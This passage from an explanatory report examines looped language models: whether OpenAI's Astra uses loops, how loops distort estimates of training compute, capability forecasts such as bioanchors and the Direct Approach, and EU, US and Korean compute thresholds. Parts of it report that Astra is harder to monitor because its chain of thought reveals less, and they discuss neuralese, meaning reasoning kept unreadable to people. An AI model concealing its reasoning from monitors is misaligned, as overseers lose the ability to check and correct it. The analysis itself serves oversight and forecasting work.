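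It is unclear whether OpenAI has confirmed this. Axios reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) that the company disputes the reporting. In Fortune, Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (2026) says that OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, said they had limited how far Astra uses the looped architecture. That would confirm it, but this is Kahn's paraphrase, and his quotes from Pachocki don't mention loops. Kahn also reports that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power, which conflicts with the measurements at equal training compute described earlier.

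OpenAI has said little about Astra's design, and its *Safety overview* (2026) doesn't mention loops, parameters or training compute. The overview does report that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that this wasn't intentional. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Astra seems able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026).

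None of this shows that Astra loops. More computation per token may let a model write fewer intermediate steps, but Raschka points out that making an ordinary model larger would have the same effect.

The most specific technical statement came from Pachocki, who wrote on 2 September that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A computation graph shows which operations need the results of others, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must run one after another.

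The statement therefore limits effective depth, at least roughly, since different kinds of layer contain different numbers of sequential operations. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's layer count. Astral Codex Ten assumes 120 for the sake of argument, which would put Astra between 60 and 240 layer passes. Very different models fit within that range:

| Distinct layers | Layers in the repeated block | Loop count | Effective depth | True compute per token ÷ 2N |
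|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | none | 1 | 240 | 1 |
| 100 | 20 | 2 | 120 | 1.2 |
| 120 | 120 | 2 | 240 | 2 |
| 60 | 60 | 4 | 240 | 4 |
| 60 | 30 | 7 | 240 | 4 |

(The last column assumes layers of equal size.) Even Huginn would pass, because its 32 loops give an effective depth of only 132. The statement therefore doesn't determine the loop count. It also doesn't determine N, because layers can be any width, or training compute, which depends on N, the number of tokens and the number of loops used in training.

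*How concerned should we be* guesses that Astra has three or four loops, on the grounds that its stack of distinct layers is probably somewhat shallower than GPT-4's but at least half as deep. Astra would need four loops if it has half as many layers as GPT-4, repeats all of them and is as deep as Pachocki's statement allows. With the same layers, two loops would be enough to match GPT-4's effective depth. The number could be higher if only a middle block repeats. The guess is reasonable, but many others also fit the evidence.

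The same essay quotes a speculation that running a block twice multiplies a model's effective size by 1.38, so that a hypothetical model with 7.25 trillion parameters would perform like one with 10 trillion. The 1.38 figure matches 2 to the power 0.46, the gain that Schwethelm and colleagues measured for the repeated block alone. For their whole two-loop model, including the layers that run once, the gain was a factor of about 1.23.

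Greenblatt also pointed out that Pachocki's statement would be true if OpenAI had set the model's loop count low but could easily raise it. Outsiders can't infer from the depth in use how many loops the model ran during training, so even an accurate count of loops in the released model might lead them to misestimate training compute.

**Training compute.** In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss Astra's size or architecture but said that the model's training run was the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that OpenAI called the run its largest ever and carried it out at its Stargate site in Texas.

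Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the hardware as Grace Blackwell NVLink72, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). OpenAI's figure of 100,000 GPUs is far more plausible than the article's description of more than 100,000 server racks, which would hold over 7 million GPUs at 72 per rack.

A Blackwell GPU of this type peaks at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, 100,000 of them perform 6.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP per day, so they would exceed GPT-4's total training compute in two to three days. A 90-day run would use 6 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

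The 90 days are an illustration, because the run's length doesn't appear to be public. Training with 8-bit numbers would double the peak speed. Brockman also said that much of the compute goes into safety and alignment, but he didn't say how much of that is part of the training run.

No outside estimate of Astra's training compute seems to be public either. Before Astra's release, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* predicted that OpenAI's next flagship would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has described the run as its largest ever, which is consistent with that prediction, but has given no number. If the run's length and utilisation became public, outsiders could estimate the compute without knowing whether Astra loops.

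### Which disagreements could reveal a loop

Looping affects the methods' estimates differently, so an outsider could look for it by comparing them. The table applies the methods to the model with 8 billion parameters that runs half of its weights four times, trained on a trillion tokens with a full backward pass. The benchmark row uses the model's equivalent parameter count of 11.6 billion.

| Method | Estimate | True value |
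|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 4.8 × 10²² FLOP | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Chips and time | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Benchmark scores | about 7 × 10²² FLOP | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Price and speed | 20 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| Obscure facts | 8 billion parameters or somewhat more | 8 billion parameters |

If N and D are known, the clearest signal of recurrent depth comes from comparing 6ND with the compute estimated from chips and training time. The simplest method is to calculate the chip utilisation that 6ND implies. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak and actual compute were 2.5 times 6ND, the implied utilisation would be 16 per cent, well below the usual range. For Huginn, the hardware-based estimate is ten times 6ND. But a model whose loops add only 36 per cent to its compute would appear to run at 29 per cent instead of 40, which looks like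 a slightly inefficient run. Failed attempts, recomputation and unreported training data can also produce such gaps, so a factor of two would be suggestive at most.

An outsider can compare a model's speed with its recall of obscure facts without any information from the developer. In the example, the size estimate is 20 billion parameters from speed and about 8 billion from recall. A mixture of experts has the opposite effect, lowering the speed estimate relative to the recall estimate, because recall depends on all of the model's parameters and speed depends mostly on the active ones. For GLM-5.4, the estimate should be about 750 billion from recall and about 54 billion from speed. Without the loop, the speed estimate would be 40 billion. An outsider who doesn't know how many parameters are active couldn't tell whether the model has a loop.

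A gap between reasoning and factual scores is weaker evidence, because an ordinary model trained heavily on mathematics can show the same gap.

Size estimates based on training chips and on serving speed both include the compute used by loops, so comparing them can't reveal a model that looped throughout training with a full backward pass. The estimates differ if the developer truncated the backward pass or added the loops later. Dividing Huginn's training compute by 6D, where D is the number of training tokens, gives 26 billion parameters, while its compute per token in use implies 50 billion. An outsider would need to know D to notice the discrepancy.

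Outsiders can measure Astra's speed and factual knowledge through the API, but they don't know the token count or the length of the training run. If Astra is a mixture of experts, its factual knowledge would probably suggest a much larger model than its speed would, whether or not it loops. If its speed suggested the larger model instead, that would be fairly good evidence of looping, provided that Astra's training included the facts in the test and OpenAI wasn't running it unusually slowly.

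## Capability forecasts that start from model size or training compute

Forecasters use estimates of model size and training compute to predict the capabilities of future AI systems. Predictions based on a looped model's parameter count usually underestimate its capabilities, while those based on its training compute usually overestimate them, because running one block four times improves a model more than running it once but less than using four different blocks. With only a few loops, both errors are small compared with the other uncertainties in these forecasts.

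### From money to ability

A typical forecast starts by estimating how much money developers will spend and how many chips that buys, which gives the training compute C. The forecaster then divides C between parameters N and training tokens D, predicts the loss from N and D, and judges what a model with that loss could do. Some forecasters skip the loss and fit benchmark scores directly to training compute.

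| Step | Usual method | Does it assume one use per parameter? |
|---|---|---|
| Money to training compute | Chips × time × speed achieved | No |
| Training compute to N and D | C = 6ND | Yes |
| N and D to loss | Chinchilla law | Yes, because N has no loop count |
| Loss to ability | Fitted curves or a theoretical argument | No, but it assumes an ordinary model's mix of knowledge and reasoning |
| Chips to number of running copies | 2N FLOP per token | Yes |

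The Chinchilla law predicts the loss as

$$L = E + A\,N^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

with E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 in the original study. Suppose a forecaster applies it to the model with 8 billion parameters that runs half of its weights four times, trained on a trillion tokens. The result depends on which size goes in as N:

| What the forecaster knows | Size used as N | Predicted loss |
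|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 8 billion | 2.04 |
| Equivalent parameter count | 11.6 billion | 2.02 |
| Training compute, divided by 6D | 20 billion | 2.00 |

The middle row is the best estimate if the measured exponent φ = 0.46 holds at this size. Using the parameter count amounts to setting φ to 0, and using the training compute amounts to setting it to 1. When Schwethelm and colleagues tested both values, their law explained 98.6 per cent of the variation in loss with φ set to 0 and 95.5 per cent with φ set to 1, compared with 99.7 per cent with the fitted exponent. All three figures are high because most of the variation comes from the compute budget. Ignoring the loops, by setting φ to 0, therefore fit their experiments better than setting it to 1.

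A forecaster who calculates training compute as 6ND makes the same error as one who forecasts from parameter count, even if the forecast is described as compute-based. The direction of the errors is clear only for loss. If loops help more with reasoning than with general text, a forecast of mathematical ability from N would be further off than a forecast of loss, and a forecast of mathematical ability from compute might be about right.

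### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast that converts computation into parameters starts from the human brain. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) asked when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra gives six possible answers, or anchors. The three "neural network" anchors together get 65 per cent of the weight, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*.

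These anchors start from the compute needed to run the model. Cotra's central figure is 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. A subjective second is the time in which the model processes as much as a person does in one second, or three to four words of text. Cotra converts this figure into a parameter count by dividing by a typical ratio of FLOP to parameters, since FLOP per parameter per forward pass stay roughly constant as a given type of network grows. She considers anything from 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second plausible and settles on about 30, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

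The parameter count P then determines how much data the model needs:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

F is the FLOP per subjective second, and K and α are constants that describe how data needs grow with model size (this α is unrelated to the one in the Chinchilla law). H is the effective horizon length, roughly the subjective time that must pass before feedback shows whether a change improved the model. The three neural network anchors differ only in H. The median requirement is about 10³¹ FLOP with a short horizon (typically half a minute) and about 10³⁸ FLOP with a long one (typically a year).

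A looped model performs more FLOP per parameter, so if F stays the same, P has to fall, and the data and training compute fall with it. Cotra expected researchers to try to raise the ratio of FLOP to parameters for this reason. She estimated α at 0.8, but the Chinchilla study later found that data should grow in proportion to parameters. Jacob Hilton pointed out in a comment on nostalgebraist's *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this would make α 1. The table applies both values to the short-horizon anchor.

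| Design | FLOP per parameter, relative to an ordinary model | Parameters | Training FLOP, α = 0.8 | Training FLOP, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10³¹ | 10³¹ |
| Half the weights run four times | 2.5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 4.8 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| Huginn's design at 32 loops | 14 | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 7 × 10²⁹ |

(The α = 1 column starts from the same 10³¹ so that it shows only the effect of looping. Hilton's point was that the starting figure should rise too, by a factor of ten for a model 100,000 times larger than those of the time.)

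Halving the training compute required brings the forecast forward by less than a year. According to Epoch AI's summary, Ajeya Cotra assumes that algorithms become twice as efficient every two to three years, the price of compute halves every two and a half years, and spending doubles every two years. Together, these trends double the effective compute a developer can buy about 1.3 times a year, so reducing the requirement by a factor of 2.1 brings the forecast forward by nine or ten months. The forecast's estimates of the training compute required span more than 20 orders of magnitude.

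Even this small effect may have the wrong sign. The calculation holds running compute fixed and assumes that a looped model with the same F is just as capable. As nostalgebraist noted in 2022, the framework forecasts transformative AI for when models use enough compute to run, so methods that get more out of a given amount of compute push its forecast later, even though they should bring transformative AI sooner. Looping can do the reverse, by adding running compute without adding capability. In the failed attempt at training Huginn, the model ignored its loops, but by this reasoning it would still have counted as closer to the brain.

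It makes more sense to hold quality fixed. By the law with φ = 0.46, a model that runs half its weights four times needs about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ parameters to match an ordinary one with 3 × 10¹⁴. It then needs 1.7 times as much compute, both per token and to train on the same data. This makes the forecast date about seven months later instead of nine or ten months earlier. The direction of this shift is more believable than its size, because the exponent comes from models with at most about a billion parameters and is applied here to one with hundreds of trillions.

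Cotra's report contains a far more extreme version of the same idea. The Genome Anchor keeps the brain-like running compute but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. The intuition is that evolution searched over compact genomes that build large brains, and that researchers might manage something similar. The parameter count is 400,000 times smaller than in the neural network anchors, and 400,000 to the power 0.8 is about 30,000. Cotra's medians differ by about that much, with 10³⁸ FLOP for the long-horizon network and 3 × 10³³ for the Genome Anchor. (The match is partly luck, since the Genome Anchor assumes a longer horizon.)

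Looping alone couldn't produce such a model. At ten tokens per second, the model would have to use each weight nearly 700,000 times per token, but the measured benefits of looping shrink after the first few passes. The genome also differs from a repeated layer because it contains instructions for growing a much larger network.

The remaining two anchors, human lifetime and evolution, estimate training FLOP directly, without a parameter count, so looping doesn't affect them. The others depend on how the best model size grows with compute, which *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* describes as a key input. That relation comes from ordinary models, so properly revising these anchors for looped models would require measuring it again.

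### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach starts from the Chinchilla law instead of the brain. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) ask how much of a model's writing an expert would have to read to tell it from human writing. They argue that if an expert can't tell after reading something as long as a scientific paper, the model must be about as competent as the people who write such papers. The method gives only an upper limit on the compute needed, because a model could be just as competent without writing like a human, as a program can play Go brilliantly in a style no human would use.

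Barnett and Besiroglu interpret E in the Chinchilla law as the part of human text that nobody could predict. L − E is then the model's own shortfall, and it also equals the average evidence, in nats per token, that an ideal judge gets from reading the text. Being 90 per cent sure takes such a judge about 1.76 nats on average. A human judge needs more text by some slowdown factor s, so the number of tokens is

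$$k \approx \frac{1.76\,s}{L - E}$$

With s = 50, the 8-billion-parameter looped model's equivalent parameter count gives a k of about 264 tokens. A forecaster would predict 248 tokens from its actual parameter count and 286 from its training compute. All three are about the length of a long paragraph or two, much shorter than a scientific paper.

To forecast from compute, Barnett and Besiroglu find the N and D that give the lowest loss for each C, subject to C = 6ND. The law with φ fits into this calculation easily. Write U for the unrolled parameter count, so that C = 6UD for a looped model with a full backward pass, and write η for the equivalent parameter count divided by the unrolled one. The looped model's loss is then

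$$L = E + A\,(\eta U)^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

If the ratio η stays the same as the model grows, a looped model with training compute C reaches the same loss as an ordinary one with ηC, whatever the other constants are. For the 20-layer designs that Schwethelm and colleagues tested, η is 0.75 with two loops, 0.58 with four and 0.46 with eight. A Direct Approach forecast of the training compute required should therefore be about 1.7 times as high for four-loop models as for ordinary ones. With the exponents they fitted, a four-loop model should also use about a fifth more compute per token than an ordinary model with the same training compute, and train on about a sixth fewer tokens, so it takes more compute to run.

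The effect on k is even smaller, because k grows only as compute to the power 0.15. At equal compute, four loops lower k by about 8 per cent. Barnett and Besiroglu place the k needed for transformative AI between about 3,000 and 142,000 tokens, with a 15 per cent chance that it is lower and a 15 per cent chance that it is higher. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top takes nearly eleven orders of magnitude more compute. Using four loops instead of none lowers k as much as cutting compute by a quarter of an order of magnitude.

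Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* turns these requirements into dates by adding trends in algorithms, investment and compute prices. If those trends together at least double effective compute every year, a factor of 1.7 delays the forecast by at most nine months. Other inputs matter far more. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a median arrival year of 2036 with Epoch's default inputs and 2065 with inputs from experienced forecasters in the XPT, a forecasting tournament. According to *Now this is forecasting*, the result is also sensitive to the Chinchilla constants, and correcting errors in them shortens the timelines. Epoch doesn't present the model's output as its authors' overall view.

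The Direct Approach could still misjudge looped models because it treats all shortfalls in predicting text alike, whether they come from a missing fact or a mistake in reasoning. If looping improves reasoning but leaves a model with fewer stored facts, two models with the same k could differ a good deal in how useful they are for research.

### How many copies a stock of chips can run

Some forecasts ask how much work AI systems could do in total once developers have trained a capable one. The chips from the training run are then free to run copies of it, so a common estimate is

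$$\text{copies} = \frac{\text{FLOP per second of the chips}}{\text{FLOP per token} \times \text{tokens per second per copy}}$$

Suppose the training run for the 8-billion-parameter looped model lasts 100 days. The chips then perform 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The model uses 40 billion FLOP per token, so the chips can run about 35,000 copies at ten tokens per second each. A forecaster who assumed 2N, or two FLOP per parameter per token, would estimate 16 billion FLOP per token and predict 87,000 copies.

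A shortcut avoids the error. When a model is trained with a full backward pass, a forward pass takes a third of the training compute per token, so in the time the training run took, the same chips can generate three tokens for every token of training data. This holds for looped models too, because the loops multiply training and forward-pass compute by the same factor. The shortcut fails for truncated backpropagation. Huginn's training took only 1.56 times as much compute per token as its forward pass at 32 loops, so its chips could generate only about half the shortcut's estimate.

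Cotra's framework doesn't have this problem, since it works with FLOP per subjective second from the start. If a model needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, chips that perform 10²² FLOP per second can run a million copies at human speed, however many parameters each copy has.

The number of copies also depends on the number of loops. At two loops, the example model takes 24 billion FLOP per token, and the same chips can run 58,000 copies, each probably a little worse than at four loops. The chips could also run 60,000 copies of an ordinary model with 11.6 billion parameters, which should have about the same loss as the example model at four loops. So at equal quality, looping reduces the AI workforce that a given stock of chips can support, unless memory is the limit or the looped copies need fewer tokens for the same work. These figures assume that chips work as efficiently when generating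 text as in training, which they often don't.

### When a loop counts as algorithmic progress

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by how much more efficient training methods have become since a base year. If a new method reaches the same results with half the FLOP, the same chips supply twice as much effective compute. Epoch AI reports that Cotra relied on a study of image recognition that found a 44-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2018, but she assumed slower progress in future. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at her forecast, she underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. When effective compute grows faster, a fixed multiplier from looping equals fewer months of that growth.

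By this definition, a loop is progress only if it lowers the compute needed for a given result. The plain four-loop design raises it, because its training compute is only 58 per cent as effective as an ordinary model's. Some two-loop models with hyperconnections had an advantage over ordinary ones. If that advantage held at large scale, it would appear in the statistics as algorithmic progress, combined with gains from better data and optimizers, and nobody could tell from the total that loops were responsible.

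A loop that only saves memory would leave effective compute unchanged or slightly lower it, because effective compute doesn't measure memory and the developer needs as much training compute as before, or more, to reach the same loss.

Miscounting training compute can make a less efficient model look more efficient. The example looped model takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, while an ordinary model of the same quality takes about 7 × 10²². An analyst who estimates the looped model's compute as 6ND gets 4.8 × 10²² and wrongly concludes that its developer has found a method 1.45 times as efficient as the standard one.

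Loopie got about 1.42 times as many operations out of the same machine time, which could cause a subtler error. An analyst who estimates compute by multiplying chip-hours by a standard utilisation would miss the extra operations and record any improvement as algorithmic progress, whereas one who counts FLOP would include them in physical compute.

Loops that a developer adds at the end of training will tend to look the most efficient when measured against training compute alone. By that measure, Z.ai's 30-billion-parameter test model looks like a big advance, but part of the compute has moved to running the model, which effective compute doesn't include.

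### Forecasts that don't use model size

Many current forecasts extrapolate from test results rather than from model size or training compute. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies heavily on this measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on more than 40 benchmarks into one score. Neither measure requires a parameter count, so a looped model's score reflects its performance on the tests.

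Any improvement from looping will show up in these trends once somebody has tested a looped model. If task lengths double every four months and looping makes them 20 per cent longer, the looped model is about a month ahead of the trend. That lead can't be distinguished on a chart from the usual scatter between models, and a forecaster has no reason to extrapolate it unless developers keep adding loops.

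This approach can't predict a change in the trend. If developers raised loop counts sharply, or if adding loops stopped helping after a period of rapid gains, the change would appear in the trend only afterwards. And a forecaster who explains the trend by growth in training compute, or predicts that it will slow when that growth slows, once again faces the problems of measuring a looped model's compute.

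### What AI 2027 expected

Recurrence plays an important part in *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company's models stop relying on written reasoning and instead pass their internal state, long lists of numbers that people can't read, back into their early layers. The scenario calls this neuralese. It arrives in early 2027, together with a long-term memory in the same form, as one of several breakthroughs that speed up AI research.

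*An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes the scenario's guess about why no leading company was known to do this in 2025, which was that the benefit was small compared with the harm to training efficiency. An ordinary transformer can learn to predict many tokens of a text in parallel. But if each token's computation needs the finished internal state from the token before, training has to go through the text one token at a time, which leaves the chips idle much of the time.

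The loops described so far avoid this problem. A looped model repeats its layers within each token, and all the tokens of a training text can go through each loop together. Looping therefore only adds arithmetic, which probably explains why this kind of recurrence reached commercial models first. It is also weaker, because the model still has to produce a token after a fixed number of loops, whereas the scenario's models could carry a line of thought across many tokens without writing it down.

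After the reports about Astra, one of the scenario's authors recalled that critics had accused them of misleading readers with a hypothetical technology, but he distinguished the scenario's kind of recurrence from Astra's. At a given effective depth, a loop gives a model no more room for hidden reasoning than the same number of distinct layers would, and OpenAI says that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also expected few loops for an economic reason. Every extra loop makes each token more expensive, so a user with a fixed budget gets fewer tokens of written reasoning, and the best balance is more likely to be at two to four times the depth than at a thousand times. Reasoning entirely in loops would also need new training methods, because models learn to reason in writing partly from people's written reasoning.

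### Why the effect is small now and how it could grow

The known commercial designs use few loops. The earlier estimates for GLM-5.4 assume 78 layers and φ = 0.46. On those estimates, a forecast from model size would be off by 12 per cent, and a forecast from training compute would be off by 20 per cent even if the model had looped throughout training. Both errors are much smaller than the factor of three that forecasters routinely accept in training compute.

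Higher loop counts would change this, and the accounting error would grow much faster than the models' ability. A model that ran all its weights 32 times would use 32 times the compute its size suggests. Under the power law, it would be equivalent to an ordinary model about five times its size, so a forecast from compute would overstate its effective size more than sixfold. Schwethelm and colleagues call their law a local approximation that leaves out any ceiling on what loops can add, so the true overstatement would probably be larger.

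If a better design brought φ close to 1, well above the 0.65 reached with hyperconnections, forecasts from training compute would be right and forecasts from parameter count would fail completely. Schwethelm and colleagues saw no sign of an exponent above 1, which would make repeated layers better than new ones. If one were found, looping would accelerate progress, because the same training compute would produce more ability than current trends assume. A method for training the scenario's stronger kind of recurrence efficiently could have a similar effect, and neither the power law nor the bounded formula would apply to it.

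## Legal thresholds in parameters and in training operations

Most laws on advanced AI set their thresholds in training operations, and a correct count of operations includes every loop. A looped model can fall below a threshold set in parameters while matching larger models above it, but those thresholds have little legal force. The practical risk is that developers may estimate their operations with the 6ND rule, which uses only the parameter count and the amount of training data and so misses the extra loops.

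### Thresholds in parameters

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently carry out a wide range of tasks. The Act's articles define these models without a parameter count, but recital 98 includes one. As the European Commission quotes it, models with "at least a billion of parameters", trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision (learning from the data itself, for example by predicting the next word), should count as general. Courts use recitals, which are part of a law's preamble, to interpret its articles, but recitals create no duties of their own. Under recital 98, the parameter count is also only one way to judge generality.

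A looped model could have fewer than a billion parameters and still match ordinary models with more than a billion. For example, a model that stores 0.9 billion parameters and runs all of them four times does as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 3.6 billion. Its equivalent parameter count is 1.7 billion under the power law and 1.2 billion under the bounded formula for dense models, if either holds for a model that loops its whole stack. This affects few models, though. Under the power law, the affected models with four loops store between about 530 million and a billion parameters. Recital 98 also leaves open whether models with fewer than a billion parameters are general, so falling below a billion doesn't exempt a model.

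In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a higher threshold, defining a dual-use foundation model partly as one with "at least tens of billions of parameters". If that means at least ten billion, the 8-billion-parameter model that runs half its weights four times falls below the threshold, even though it has the quality of an 11.6-billion-parameter model and the compute of a 20-billion-parameter one. A model had to meet every condition in the definition, so one with too few parameters would have fallen outside it even if it met the others.

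The order's reporting duty nevertheless depended on the number of training operations. Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, a month before Huginn came out.

The parameter count has legal force in one part of the AI Act. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, which brings stricter duties, and Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a reprint of the text, the first criterion is the number of parameters. The annex sets no threshold for it, so a looped model has no parameter limit to stay under. Another criterion is training compute, measured in FLOP or indicated by the cost, time or energy of training. All of these rise with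 the number of loops, so an official who considered every criterion would have a good chance of noticing that a model had used more compute than expected for its size.

### Thresholds in operations

| Rule | Threshold | How it describes the count |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines: general-purpose model | 10²³ | compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" |
| EU AI Act: presumption of high-impact capabilities | 10²⁵ | "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" |
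| US Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | 10²⁶ | "integer or floating-point operations" |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | "integer or floating-point operations", including later modifications |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | "integer or floating-point operations" |
| South Korea's decree under its AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | cumulative compute used for training |

The AI Act itself sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model trained with more compute than this is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation.

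The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence, publishes the weights and doesn't charge for it, only the copyright policy and the summary are required. The guidelines don't bind providers or the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

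The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the amendments didn't suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary from the end of July, still gives 10²³ FLOP as the criterion.

California's law counts compute from the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". It gives no formula for estimating it and exempts no type of operation, so a second pass through a layer counts the same as the first. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In South Korea, the compute threshold is one of several conditions a system must meet before the safety duties apply.

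All of these rules count operations, but the European Commission chose this measure partly as a substitute for model size and amount of data. The Commission explains that training compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into one figure, which is "typically proportional" to their product. It set the threshold of 10²³ FLOP by estimating the training compute of eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. The smallest, trained on 36 trillion tokens, took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the criterion covers some models with fewer than the one billion parameters mentioned in the recital.

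Looping changes the amount of training compute used per parameter and per training token. Two models with the same number of parameters and the same training data can therefore fall on different sides of the threshold for training operations if one runs its layers more times.

### What the Commission counts

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines defines training compute in two ways. For the 10²³ criterion, it counts "the total amount of compute directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For the 10²⁵ presumption, it uses a broader measure, cumulative training compute, which includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

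The broader measure of training compute follows the AI Act's preamble. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* includes compute used for activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

Synthetic data is text that a model generates for use in training. If the public can't access that text, the European Commission counts the forward passes that produced it toward training compute, including those for text the developer discarded. If a looped model generates the text, the count includes every loop. For a model with 100 billion parameters that runs 70 per cent of them twice, generating a trillion tokens adds 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, while the usual 2N estimate gives 2 × 10²³.

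When a developer builds a model on existing weights, the compute used to train those weights also counts toward the new model's total. The two Ouro models share their first training stage, so its compute counts toward each model's total, even though the developer ran that stage only once.

The list of exclusions includes evaluations, failed experiments, the training of a larger model from which the new one learned, and the training of separate models that score its answers. It also includes the "recomputation of activations to save memory". (Activations are the intermediate results that Huginn's training code discarded and recalculated.)

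The exclusion of recomputation probably lowers the hardware-based estimate for Huginn from 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²³. It doesn't cover additional loops through the same weights, because each loop starts from a new state and produces another, whereas recomputation reproduces a result the model already had.

### The exact wording on 6ND

Providers may use any estimation method, and the European Commission describes two. One, the hardware-based approach, is the chips-and-time method described earlier, which automatically counts the computation in the loops.

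The architecture-based approach multiplies the number of passes in training by the number of operations in a full pass, where a full pass is a forward and a backward pass together. This also works for a looped model, because all the loops belong to the same pass. Only after giving this general rule does the Commission introduce the shortcut. "For some dense large language models based on the transformer architecture", it writes, training compute may be approximated by

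$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

where P is "the total number of model parameters" and D the total number of training tokens.

The word "some" allows for exceptions, and "dense" excludes mixtures of experts, but a provider can't tell from either word how to treat loops. A looped model without experts is a dense transformer, and its total number of parameters is its stored count, so a provider who follows the formula literally will not count the loops.

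A footnote defines a model as "large" if it has many more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. For a context of 4,096 tokens, one twelfth is 341, and every language model has far more parameters than that. The test is meant to ensure that attention over the context is a negligible part of the compute, but it fails to do so. It should instead compare a twelfth of the context with the model's width, as the ratio given earlier for attention compute shows. Ouro passes the test as written by a huge margin, although attention adds more than a fifth to the smaller Ouro model's training compute.

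The guidelines also require providers to count all operations equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Training in 8-bit arithmetic makes the chips faster but doesn't reduce the count.

### When 6ND leaves the margin

The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate within "an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". A provider who reports 6ND for a looped model with a full backward pass leaves out this fraction of the reported figure:

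$$\frac{6ND\,[1+f(r-1)] - 6ND}{6ND} = f\,(r-1)$$

The estimate is therefore outside the margin once f(r − 1) exceeds 0.3. If the backward pass covers only the last k loops, f(r + 2k − 3)/3 replaces f(r − 1). The table shows how much of a model a developer can loop before plain 6ND is off by more than 30 per cent.

| Loop count | Largest looped share, full backward pass | Largest looped share, backward pass through one loop |
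|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 90% |
| 3 | 15% | 45% |
| 4 | 10% | 30% |
| 8 | 4% | 13% |

Few looped models are within these limits. Running half the weights four times gives f(r − 1) = 1.5, five times the margin of 0.3. GLM-5.4 may run 28 of its 78 layers twice after its later conversion. A model that did so from the start of training would have a value of 0.36, slightly above the margin.

A developer that left out the loops on purpose could hardly claim to meet the best-judgement condition, even if the error were below 30 per cent, because it knows how often its own model loops. The margin is meant for real uncertainty, and looped models have some. For the smaller Ouro model, attention over long texts alone uses up most of the margin.

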